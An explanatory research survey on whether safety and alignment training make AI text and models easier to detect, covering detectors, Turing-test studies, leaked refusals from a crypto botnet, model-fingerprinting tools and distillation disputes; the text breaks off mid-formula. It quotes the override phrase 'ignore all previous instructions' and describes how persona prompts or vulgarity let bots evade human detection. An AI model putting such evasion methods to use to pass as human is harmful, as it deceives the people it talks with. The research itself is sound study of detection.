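Alignment is training that makes a model behave as people want, and it covers much of post-training, including safety training. Detection software often recognises text from aligned models more easily than text from base models, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Aligned models' longer and more regular answers explain the difference better than their caution does. Caution helps people a little in recognising an AI when they chat with an unknown partner, and a great deal in the rare case when someone publishes a refusal by mistake.

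### How detectors work

A trained detector learns from labelled examples of human and AI writing. It does well on texts that resemble those examples and often does badly on new subjects or new models. A detector based on word probabilities runs the text through a language model and checks how well that model would have predicted each word. The usual measure is surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability the model gave the word)

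A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/100 has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits. Language models mostly choose likely words, so their text tends to have low and even surprisal, while people mix likely words with unlikely ones.

### Before and after preference training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) compared three stages of Meta's Llama-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after preference training with reinforcement learning. The comparison covered two tasks: following general instructions, such as explaining the rules of badminton, and answering questions from the Stack Exchange websites, where answers often mix prose with code.

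For each comparison, 100 AI texts and 100 human texts were then scored by two detectors: GPTZero, which is a trained detector, and Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on word probabilities. The figures below give the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1.

| Task and detector | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
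|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Stack Exchange, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Stack Exchange, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that preference training tends to make text easier to detect, but only the top half of the table supports this. On Stack Exchange questions, Fast-DetectGPT did worse after the training, and GPTZero's final score was close to its starting score. With 100 texts of each kind, a standard formula gives each score an uncertainty of roughly 0.04 to 0.08 either way. The fall from 0.91 to 0.84 could therefore be largely chance, but the rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is much too large for that.

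Detection scores may have risen because the model was learning from AI text, as Xu and Zubiaga suggest. An older OpenAI model wrote the answers used for supervised fine-tuning, and other language models ranked answers in place of people. A less serious problem is that the detectors were partly comparing different subjects, since the human texts in the instruction task were experts' answers to biomedical questions. That mismatch was present at all three stages, so it can't easily explain why scores rose from one to the next.

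### Eight versions of Olmo

A second comparison used newer models. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, built a detector called DivEye, which summarises the surprisal of a text in nine numbers. Some measure its overall level and spread, and others measure how sharply it changes from one word to the next. A small classifier learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of AI text.

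Basani and Chen tested DivEye on eight versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the base model, versions tuned to follow instructions and versions trained to reason at length. They trained one detector on three-quarters of the texts from all the versions, together with human texts, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 97.33% on the base model, the lowest of the eight, and 100% on some of the tuned versions. They infer that alignment consistently makes text easier to detect.

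So few errors are weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper describes a set of 600 texts but doesn't say how many were used to test each version. An accuracy of 97.33% would fit four mistakes in 150 texts, or two in 75. If the base model and a tuned model were equally easy to detect and each was tested on 150 texts, all four mistakes would fall on the same model about one time in eight. With two mistakes and 75 texts per model, this would happen about half the time.

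The training data also favoured detection of the tuned models, because most of DivEye's AI examples came from versions with some post-training. A fairer test would train one detector on the base model's text and another on tuned text, then test each on both kinds. It would also need texts that are harder to classify, because a detector that is already right 97% of the time has almost no room to improve.

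### Length, variety or caution?

In one of Xu and Zubiaga's examples from the instruction task, the base model was asked which soil suits a cactus and replied, "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." After preference training, the model wrote about 85 words on acidity, compost, watering and sunlight. The longer answer gives a detector much more text to analyse, but it contains no refusal, safety warning or expression of doubt.

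Supervised fine-tuning roughly tripled the average length of the outputs, and preference training lengthened them further. Both detectors, especially GPTZero, generally did better on longer texts. Basani and Chen found the same when they cut texts short. DivEye scored 0.62 on 10-token fragments and 0.88 on 256-token passages, on the same scale as the table above.

The outputs also became more repetitive. Xu and Zubiaga found that the share of distinct short word sequences fell from 0.42 for the base model to 0.24 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.18 after preference training. Length probably explains part of this fall too, since a longer text has more chances to repeat itself. Their measure of how similar the outputs were in meaning changed little over the same stages, from 0.06 to 0.09 and then 0.07. The evidence that wording became less varied is therefore stronger than the evidence that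 content did.

But length can't be the whole explanation. Fast-DetectGPT's performance was fairly stable across lengths, yet its score on instructions rose as much as GPTZero's. In Anand and colleagues' comparison, the tuned models also looked more AI-like than the base models even at similar lengths. More predictable wording is a plausible reason, since detectors like Fast-DetectGPT measure predictability.

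AI text can become easier to detect without training the model to be cautious. The instruction data Xu and Zubiaga used was meant to train the model to give answers people would prefer, with no particular focus on safety. Some of the Olmo versions whose text DivEye detected perfectly were reasoning models trained heavily on mathematics and code. Safety training might still make text even easier to detect. Researchers could test this by running detectors on ordinary answers of equal length from the copies of Tulu 3 trained with and without safety data.

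### How reliable are detectors now?

A detector's score depends heavily on who chose the test. RAID, a public benchmark of more than six million texts, lets outside teams compare their detectors on the same material. Its main measure is the share of AI texts a detector catches when it is set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. In results that Basani and Chen collected in April 2025, a detector called Desklib AI caught 94.9%, DivEye 93.6%, the widely used Binoculars 79.0% and the older GLTR 59.7%. These figures somewhat overstate how good the leading detectors are, because the texts come from models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. They don't show how well any detector works on the assistants of late 2026. Wrongly flagging one human text in 20 would also be unacceptable in most disputes about authorship.

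The Binoculars detector's scores can depend heavily on the text it is tested on. Its developers reported scores above 0.99 on the same scale as before, where 1 is perfect, but Basani and Chen measured 0.71 on MAGE, a benchmark that mixes many subjects and models. Although they were promoting a competing detector, they also cite an independent study and a 2024 competition in which Binoculars did much worse on unfamiliar text.

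The gap between test performance and ordinary use can be even larger. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) used a detector that OpenAI offered at the time and averaged its scores over each Twitter account's posts. These averages separated bots from people fairly well on a test set of 1,140 of each. Yang and Menczer then applied the same threshold to 1,986 random accounts, and 815 (41%) were labelled as bots. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious.

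Some of the false alarms came from accounts with only one or two very short posts. The threshold was 52.7 out of 100, and "thank you" and "amen" scored over 60. Bots were also much rarer among the random accounts than in the test set, where they made up half. That detector is old, but both problems remain. DivEye's weak result on 10-token fragments suggests that very short text is still hard to classify.

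### What people notice in conversation

People can look for signs of AI that software would miss, and in a conversation they can provoke those signs. The usual experiment is the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and decides whether the partner is a person or a machine. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest one, an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month, in anonymous two-minute chats. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and had instructions to play invented characters, many of whom used slang or made spelling mistakes.

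Jannai and colleagues compared how well players did using different approaches. The last column in the table is the average of the two before it, which helps separate skill from a habit of guessing "human" or "bot".

| What the player did | Bots identified | Humans identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 60% | 73% | 66.5% |
| Asked for something that AI usually refuses | 64.9% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
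| Was rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 76.2% | 69.9% |
| Was very polite | 52.2% | 80.9% | 66.6% |
| Talked about social media trends | 55.4% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Used typical AI phrases | 54.6% | 80.5% | 67.6% |

Asking for something forbidden helped by only about three percentage points. Polite players were worse than others at recognising bots but better at recognising humans. Their average accuracy was almost identical to everyone else's, so they were just more willing to believe that their partner was a person.

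Even the three-point gain may not come from the requests themselves. Players chose their own approach, and those who thought to test a bot with a forbidden request may have been better judges anyway. The game also ended a chat when its filter flagged a player's message, so the most extreme requests never got a reply.

Asking about controversial subjects did not reliably help players identify bots. Players identified bots in 68% of about 2,500 chats about geopolitical conflicts, but did no better than usual when they asked about religious beliefs or personal opinions. Jannai and colleagues suggest that the bots may have lacked information about current conflicts. If so, safety training had little to do with players' success in those chats.

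Players also broke taboos to prove that they were human. When a player made a request that AI usually refuses, the partner recognised the player as human 85.1% of the time, and for rude players the figure was 86.7%. This works only while bots stay polite, and an operator could make a bot harder to detect by telling it to swear. Players identified vulgar bots just 52.1% of the time, less often than bots in general.

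Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, have run longer tests and asked judges to explain their decisions. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges relied mainly on linguistic style (35% of reasons) and on social and emotional traits (27%). Many thought the AI's replies were generic or lacked personality. Jones and Bergen suggest that training models to avoid controversial opinions may contribute to this blandness, along with the general tendency to produce likely text. They proposed checking this with models that had not gone through reinforcement learning, but did not do so in that study.

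In a more controlled experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a stricter test, in which each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes and had to pick the human.

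The result depended mostly on the model's instructions. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its prompt described an introverted 19-year-old who wrote very short messages, used slang and didn't know much about the world. They picked it 36% of the time when the prompt only told it to convince the judge that it was human. Both versions had the same safety training, so a page of instructions was enough to hide whatever trace that training left from the judges.

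The judges in Jones and Bergen's study did best when they said something strange or tried a jailbreak, which is an attempt to talk a model out of its rules, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few tried either. Far more made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen don't report how often an AI refused a request, so their results can't show whether refusals or other odd replies gave it away.

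Expecting an AI to be polite and helpful sometimes misled the judges. The 2025 experiment included ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s with no safety training. Judges picked it as the human over a real person 23% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o (21%). One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Another chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't know how to be unhelpful.

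### Refusals left in published text

Safety training is most revealing when a person or program publishes a model's output without reading it. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023.

Yang and Menczer checked a sample of 100 of these accounts and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. So although the phrase was good evidence that an AI had written the words, it did not reliably show that an AI was running the account.

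Some of the other accounts had something else in common, which was that they kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. This led Yang and Menczer to 1,140 accounts that followed one another, used stolen photographs and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Among these accounts' recent tweets, 1,205 gave away that a language model had written them:

| What the tweet revealed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
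| Refusal to write harmful content | 980 | 81.3% |
| Inability to do the task, such as browsing Twitter | 148 | 12.3% |
| Refusal of other forbidden requests, such as investment advice | 49 | 4.1% |
| Positive message that mentioned being an AI | 23 | 2.0% |
| Other | 5 | 0.4% |

The two kinds of refusal account for 85% of these tweets, so this is an unusually direct case of safety training exposing an AI. Harmful instructions are more likely to produce a refusal, as Yang and Menczer point out, so they are overrepresented among the tweets that gave the bots away. The 85% figure therefore does not mean that most of the bots' instructions were harmful.

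Anyone who read the self-revealing tweets would have known at once where they came from, but detection software did not reliably catch them. OpenAI's detector gave them very high scores, while GPTZero rated them close to zero, like the rest of the bots' tweets.

In early 2024, shoppers found similar phrases on Amazon, in listings whose product names were refusals citing OpenAI's policy, and a radiology journal published a case report in which one sentence broke off into an apology from an AI language model. These cases don't show how common AI writing is in shops or journals, because most people who use AI probably delete such phrases. One leaked sentence also doesn't prove that an AI wrote the rest of the article.

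The odds calculation from the Federalist Papers shows why a leaked refusal is strong evidence of AI authorship, though its absence is almost no evidence against it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of AI-written posts contain a leaked refusal and that one in 100,000 human posts contains the same words for some other reason. Finding the phrase multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 0.01/0.00001, or 1,000. Not finding it multiplies them by 0.99/0.99999, or about 0.99, which barely changes them.

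The botnet's real leak rate was probably about that low. The accounts had around 150 tweets each, or some 170,000 in total, so 1,205 leaks would be roughly 0.7%. Even this may overstate how careless such operators are, because all 1,140 accounts were found by searching for the phrase. The search would have missed any account in the same network that had never posted it.

Quotation and parody make the phrase more common in human writing, which weakens it as evidence of AI authorship. If one in 200 human posts on a forum about chatbots quoted it, finding the phrase there would only double the odds of AI authorship, under the same assumption about leaks. In *Human or Not?*, variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages from humans, many of whom were pretending to be bots. When real bots used such phrases, players identified them as bots 67.9% of the time.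 In the remaining cases, players decided the bot was a person, and some may have thought it was joking.

The phrase is also becoming outdated. Apart from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* rarely mentioned being an AI when they refused, so a search for the 2023 wording would miss most of their refusals. A better search would include newer refusal phrases, but people also use many of these, such as "I can't help with that".

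## Can a few questions identify a hidden model?

An investigator who wants to know which model runs inside an application can prepare questions in advance and have a program compare the answers. Prepared questions can be better than the ones judges in Turing tests make up as they go. Eight prepared questions were enough to pick the right model out of 42 in over 95% of tests. One of the eight was a harmful request, but newer methods get good results without provoking any refusals.

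### Choosing the questions

The eight questions come from LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It is named after Nmap, a program that can recognise a distant computer's operating system from its replies to unusual messages. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of attacks run by AI agents, credits LLMmap with introducing robust active identification of language models.

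A good question has to draw different answers from different versions, and steady answers from one version in different set-ups. Pasquini and colleagues write these two requirements as formulas:

between versions: choose q to maximise the average of d(Mᵥ(q), Mᵥ′(q))

within a version: choose q to minimise the average of d(s(Mᵥ(q)), s′(Mᵥ(q)))

Here q is the question, Mᵥ(q) is version v's answer to it, and d is the distance between two answers. The first average is over pairs of versions, v and v′, and the second is over pairs of set-ups, s and s′, for the same version.

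A question can score well on both measures and still fail to identify any version by itself. Suppose 42 versions refuse a request in six stock sentences, with seven versions sharing each sentence, and no set-up changes the wording. Two versions picked at random would give different refusals 85% of the time, and each version would always give the same one, but a refusal would only narrow the candidates to seven. A second question might have seven possible answers, each shared by six versions. If the seven versions in each group all answered it differently, the two questions together would identify all 42.

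Pasquini and colleagues therefore judged questions by what they added to a set. They started with about 50, some of which ChatGPT had written, and repeatedly added the one that most improved a classifier's accuracy. They ranked the resulting eight by how effective each was individually:

| Kind of question | Rank |
|---|---|
| Which model it is, or who made it | 1st and 6th |
| A plainly harmful request | 2nd |
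| Facts about the model's own training | 3rd and 5th |
| A public issue on which assistants give a predictable answer | 4th and 8th |
| A greeting that mixes languages | 7th |

Models often misstate their own identity, but a false answer is still useful if one version gives it regularly and others don't.

### From answers to a verdict

LLMmap converts each question and answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, a step called embedding. A small neural network then combines the eight pairs and predicts which of the 42 versions gave the answers.

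To train the network, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 set-ups for each version. They varied the sampling settings and the system prompt, and sometimes added document search or instructions to reason step by step. The tests used none of the system prompts or settings from training, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising how a model behaves in one application.

With all eight questions, accuracy averaged 95.3%, compared with 2.4% for guessing. The first three questions alone gave 90%. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Meta's Llama 3 70B. In most of those errors, LLMmap confused it with a version of Llama that another company had trained further.

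These models are now outdated. The six closed ones came from OpenAI and Anthropic and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the companies have long since replaced. The method can be retrained on new models, but the 95.3% result is weak evidence of how well it would do on them.

### Are refusals like error messages?

Pasquini and colleagues compare refusals to error messages. They claim that a refusal's wording can be unique to a model version and that the operator's instructions hardly change it.

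The first claim fits some older models. Besides GPT-4o's stock apology, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found 141 refusals without a reason from the smaller Llama 3.1 model, mostly slight variations of "I can't fulfill that request." But the larger Llama 3.1 model refuses in almost the same way, so the wording suggests the model family but not the version. Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons, which makes the refusals less like error codes.

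Some evidence supports the second claim. When Pasquini and colleagues tried to neutralise the operator's instructions, identity questions became more reliable, but harmful requests improved little as a test. They explain that models already prioritise refusing such requests. This is probably true of plainly harmful requests, but not of borderline ones, as Nova Pro's response to a cautious system prompt showed in the biology study.

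Filters can also hide a model, because a filter may return the same message whichever model is behind it. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) ran LLMmap's eight questions through the kinds of filters that applications use. One filter flagged three of the questions as attempts to override instructions, and another flagged four as attempts to break the model's rules. A third checked whether the questions suited an application's purpose, and across 18 applications it rejected them in 133 of 144 cases. An investigator who sends these questions to a well-guarded application may therefore learn only about its filters.

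### How much do the safety questions add?

Three of LLMmap's eight questions rely on a model's training to be harmless, but only one of them, a harmful request, normally produces a refusal. Other experiments are needed to infer how much that request by itself helps identify the model.

Accuracy fell sharply when an application disguised its refusals and its answers about identity as a defence. The application replaced those answers with a fixed sentence or with another model's answer, and the classifier treated the replacements as genuine. The drop therefore measures the harm done by misleading answers and is a poor guide to how much information is lost when a question is left out.

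In a follow-up, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the questions that triggered the defence with other kinds, and accuracy returned to a level comparable with the original. Sets of 30 everyday tasks, such as recommending a film or listing news websites, chosen at random from a public collection, reached about 90% accuracy, the same as LLMmap's three best questions. Specialised questions therefore reduce the number needed, but everyday tasks can provide the same information.

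Removing a model's refusals also barely changes its LLMmap signature. Pasquini and colleagues compared five modified versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original, and the one that no longer refused harmful requests was the closest match. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, likewise found that LLMmap usually identifies such a model as the original. This makes sense if only one of the eight answers, the one to the harmful request, changes much. A human reader would notice that change immediately, but LLMmap combines that answer with seven others that are close to the original model's.

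### Identification from single words

The signature in *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) relies on how badly language models choose at random. When Bruckner repeatedly asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always chose 42, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner left refusals out of the signature so that changes to a service's safety measures would not affect it.

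Bruckner used ten such tasks, including colours, animals, cities and coin flips, in four languages. The 165 models each answered all 40 task-language combinations up to 30 times. The whole collection took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

The signature is the set of 40 distributions, meaning how often each answer occurred. To compare two distributions P and Q, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

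JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

M is the average of P and Q, and each sum runs over the possible answers x. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 37 otherwise, M gives 42 a probability of 0.75 and 37 a probability of 0.25, and the divergence is about 0.31.

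For a single combination of task and language, the median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models. Bruckner then averaged the divergences over all combinations to test claims such as "this service runs model X", which a customer might want to check before trusting a reseller. At the threshold where both error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the error rate was 10.6%, and with one combination it was 23.3%.

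Checking a claim about which model is hidden is easier than identifying the model without one. At a threshold with a 7.3% false-match rate, a model would also match about 12 of the other 164 on average. An investigator could choose the closest match, but Bruckner doesn't report how often that would be the exact model. The closest match belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

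The method also has gaps that matter for hidden models:

- Bruckner wrote the system prompt for every test, so the results don't show what happens when an operator has added instructions of its own.
- The method needs an immediate answer, which excludes models that always reason before replying.
- The same model can look different on different companies' servers. In 10 of 34 such comparisons, the distance was large enough to overlap with the distances between different models.
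- Nobody has yet measured how the signatures change over several months.

The choice of task matters too. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time, so getting that answer once would rule out very little. Bruckner's method partly avoids this problem by using many tasks and counting how often each answer appears.

Richardeau and colleagues also used models' failure to choose randomly, but with longer sequences. Their tool, FLIPS, prompts a model for 500 random choices between two symbols and calculates 57 statistics from the result, such as how often the sequence switches from one symbol to the other. It is meant to identify the exact configuration, including the system prompt and sampling settings. With 32 sequences, it identified the correct configuration 77% of the time, out of 237 configurations of 25 models.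 Most errors confused configurations of the same model, and it got the underlying model wrong only about 1% as often as guessing would.

An earlier version of the paper reported 96.2% accuracy with only eight sequences, but a programming error had inflated the result. The code replaced missing statistics with an average for the same configuration, calculated before the data was split for training and testing. The same number then appeared in both parts and worked like a hidden label. Without the error, the original method scored 24.6%. Richardeau and colleagues corrected the paper after other researchers reported the problem, and their redesigned method reaches 60.1% with eight sequences.

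### Questions that suit the application

AdaptPrint deals with two of LLMmap's weaknesses, its conspicuous questions and the influence of the operator's instructions. It has another language model write questions about the application's subject instead of using a fixed list, so a shopping assistant gets questions about shopping. The questions must lead to fairly stable reasoning but leave room for differences in wording.

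The tool then compares the hidden model with each candidate in three ways:

1. **Direct.** The candidates answer the same question.
2. **Continuation.** The candidates receive the first part of the hidden model's answer and continue it. The tool tries three starting points and keeps each candidate's two best scores.
3. **Follow-up.** The hidden model and the candidates all answer a second question, with the first question and the hidden model's answer as context.

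The second and third comparisons give the candidates text that the operator's instructions have already shaped, so they get some of the effect of the hidden system prompt without anyone having to discover it. Similarity of meaning and shared word sequences each count for half of a comparison's score, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

Li and colleagues tested 12 hidden models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates. AdaptPrint was right 80.6% of the time with three initial questions, which required six messages to the application. With one initial question, accuracy was between 56.0% and 65.7%. The filters that had flagged up to half of LLMmap's questions for safety reasons flagged none of AdaptPrint's.

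LLMmap scored 36.6% in the same test, but it had only one reference set-up for each candidate, and Pasquini and colleagues recommend averaging over many. With more set-ups and only 12 candidates, LLMmap reached 57.4% and AdaptPrint 87.0%. Li and colleagues were promoting their own tool, AdaptPrint, but LLMmap's result is still far below the 95.3% originally reported. Some of the system prompts were much longer than the examples Pasquini and colleagues published, which may explain part of the drop.

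A third tool, ZeroPrint, scored 48.1% and 78.2% in these two tests, also without safety questions. Shao, Chen and colleagues designed it to send a model computer code to complete, replace a few words with similar ones, and measure how the answers change (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2026).

Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 was the hardest model for AdaptPrint to identify because it writes long answers. If an answer contains all 100 word sequences of a shorter one plus 200 others, the overlap score is only 100/300, or 0.33. Li and colleagues tried a measure that ignores the extra material. It identified mimo-v2.5 in 13 of 18 cases, but using it for every model cut overall accuracy to 32.4%. Results also depended on the quality of the questions, and the method could fail if an application sends different messages to different models.

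The 27 candidates were mostly small or inexpensive models, and none came from Anthropic. The test therefore doesn't show whether AdaptPrint can tell the leading companies' best models apart.

### If no refusal is needed

A developer or operator can't hide a model just by making its refusals look like those of other models. Its answers about shopping or random numbers would still differ from theirs, unless the operator also made those answers imitate another model's. Some methods don't need the model's answers. *Say Shibboleth* describes research that used the actions and timings a website recorded to identify which of 14 models was controlling a web-browsing agent.

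LLMmap's success with a mixed set of questions doesn't show that refusals carry a strong signature, because sets that don't trigger refusals can do about as well. To measure what refusals contribute, researchers would have to compare equally long sets with and without harmful requests, choosing the best questions for each and testing both on current models.

Although models can be identified without refusals, safety training may still affect their other answers. Using only models' random sequences, FLIPS had a 75.4% success rate in recognising those whose refusals had been removed. Removing refusals therefore left a trace in a task unrelated to safety. But any change to a model's weights might leave such a trace, since FLIPS also recognised many models that had only been compressed.

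### A model the tool has never seen

All the accuracy figures so far assume that the right model is among the candidates. LLMmap's open-set tool makes it easy to add more. Its network turns a model's answers into a signature of 384 numbers, and learns to produce similar signatures for the same version and different ones for different versions. To add a model, an investigator asks it the eight questions in several set-ups, averages the signatures and stores the average. The tool identifies a hidden model by finding the stored signature closest to the hidden model's.

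This version was right 91% of the time for models used in training. Accuracy was 81% when Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of training and added its signature later, and about the same for ten other models that had played no part in developing the tool.

A simple distance cutoff worked poorly for detecting models without stored signatures, because typical distances vary between model families. Pasquini and colleagues instead trained a second classifier on the pattern of distances, including their average, minimum and spread. It was 82.3% accurate at detecting whether a model had a stored signature, compared with 50% for guessing.

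As with the detector of AI essays, many flags will be false if unrecorded models are rare. If 100 of 1,000 applications ran an unrecorded model, and the classifier were equally accurate on recorded and unrecorded models, it would correctly flag about 82 applications and wrongly flag about 159.

AdaptPrint names a model only if the best candidate leads the second-best by at least a set margin. A larger margin prevents more false identifications but also rejects more correct ones. The rule works best when an unknown model resembles several candidates about equally, and it could fail when the list contains one close relative of that model.

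FLIPS also has the most difficulty with closely related configurations. When one in ten configurations was missing from its records, it flagged only 41% of the missing ones as new, and only 23% of the configurations it flagged were in fact missing. In 91% of cases, the known configuration it ranked closest differed from the missing one in a single respect, such as the system prompt. Detection improved considerably when every missing configuration differed from the known ones in at least two respects. A model from an unfamiliar developer may therefore be easier to recognise as new than the next release from a familiar one.

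## Can refusals show which model another was built from?

The wording of a refusal can show that a model has learned from another company's text, but not that its developer started from that company's model. Someone with access to both models' weights can test for shared ancestry more directly. One such test, which compares the models' internal responses to harmful requests, has given excellent results, though perhaps for reasons that have little to do with safety.

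A model can descend from another in two ways. Its developer may modify the older model's weights, for instance by training them further, or may train a separate model on the older one's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation passes on behaviour but not weights. Text can also pass from one model to another by accident.

### Borrowed refusals

In December 2023, xAI's chatbot Grok declined a request, citing "OpenAI's use case policy". The Hindu reported that a user posted a screenshot and that others asked whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's code. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, answered that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that Grok had accidentally learned from some of them. Daily Dot also quoted him as saying that the problem was very rare and that xAI had used no OpenAI code.

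Anyone who judged that refusal by its wording would have confidently but wrongly attributed it to OpenAI. Babuschkin's explanation is plausible, since ChatGPT's refusals were already on many public pages, including the bot tweets that Yang and Menczer had collected that spring. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of models that mistakenly refer to other companies' services, similarly links these mix-ups to general training data that mentions those services.

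### Borrowed names

Models also give the wrong name when asked who they are. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models with downloadable weights that did so, and eight of them named OpenAI or one of its products. One that called itself ChatGPT was a version of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, that another developer had trained further.

That list dates from 2024, but the problem persists. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, tested 102 models with 32 questions and greetings and no system prompt. The post gives both 36 and 38 as the number of models that identified as a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its replies and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 39%, counting claims in their written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in reply to one question and DeepSeek in reply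 to another.

A model giving the wrong name is weak evidence of distillation, because it may be picking one of the best-known assistants. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial conversations to test whether models keep to their own identity, found that most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A commenter on the March survey pointed out that some models trained on text from before 2022 and never taught a name say they are Siri or Alexa. It is implausible that their developers distilled those assistants.

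Even a correct name gives limited information. Variengien (2026) found in *LLMs don’t know who they are* that, without a system prompt, the latest Claude and OpenAI models named the right family but did not correctly identify their version.

### The Kimi K3 dispute

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much people can read into the name a model gives itself. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In July 2026, users reported that K3 was calling itself Claude. Michael Kratsios, a US technology official, then accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). AI researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI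 experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that on 17 July, K3 said it was Claude in 4 of 10 runs when asked directly who it was. Three days later it gave its own name all ten times, which suggests that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. The paper also describes a separate study by Ryan Greenblatt, in which most of K3's claims to be Claude came from one phrasing of the question. When Greenblatt supplied the start of an answer, K3 completed it with dated product codes for Claude models, which the real Claude models never give for themselves. Such codes also appear in software logs and public programs, so K3 need not have learned them from Claude's answers.

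K3's writing style gave little sign that it was Claude. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, compared with 11% for K3 and none for GPT-5.2. K3 used dashes about as often as GPT-5.2, while Sonnet used none. The researchers conclude that K3's weights contain some idea of being Claude, but that this does not prove K3 was distilled from Claude.

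Anthropic's accusation may still be right, because it concerns activity on the company's own service. Account records could show that someone collected Claude's answers, even if the finished model showed no sign of it.

### Text alone can transfer an identity

Experiments confirm that a model can come to identify as another without sharing its weights. For *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Zhong (2026) collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, removed every example that named a model or a company, and trained open models on the rest. Many of them began to identify as GPT or Claude.

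In a follow-up, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, models wrote answers in the style of other models. Models trained on those answers learned the imitated style, but their claims about their identity leaned towards the model that had written the text. A model's style and claimed identity can therefore point to different sources, and neither has to match the source of its weights.

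Refusals are less reliably inherited. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American models on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a scale of censorship, DeepSeek scored 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions about other subjects. The trained models stayed at the level of the original American model. The researchers work for CTGT, which offers a finance model and has an interest in this result. The training was also meant to teach financial reasoning, which may rarely touch on Chinese politics. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own retrained version of Llama did learn to avoid the sensitive subjects. What a model inherits probably depends on which of the older model's answers it learns from.

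Missing refusals don't rule out distillation. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that these models have in practice lacked safeguards to match their abilities. The company has a commercial reason to stress this danger, but if it is right, a developer could copy much of Claude's ability without copying most of its refusals.

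### Comparing models from the inside

To find out whether two models share weights, an investigator needs a trait that a model can't acquire from text alone. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Zhenyu Xu and Victor Sheng look at what happens inside a model when it reads a harmful request.

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B there are 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Xu and Sheng ran about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations at the last token of every prompt. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the two groups separately:

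μℓ(harmful) = average activation in layer ℓ over the harmful prompts

μℓ(harmless) = average activation in layer ℓ over the harmless prompts

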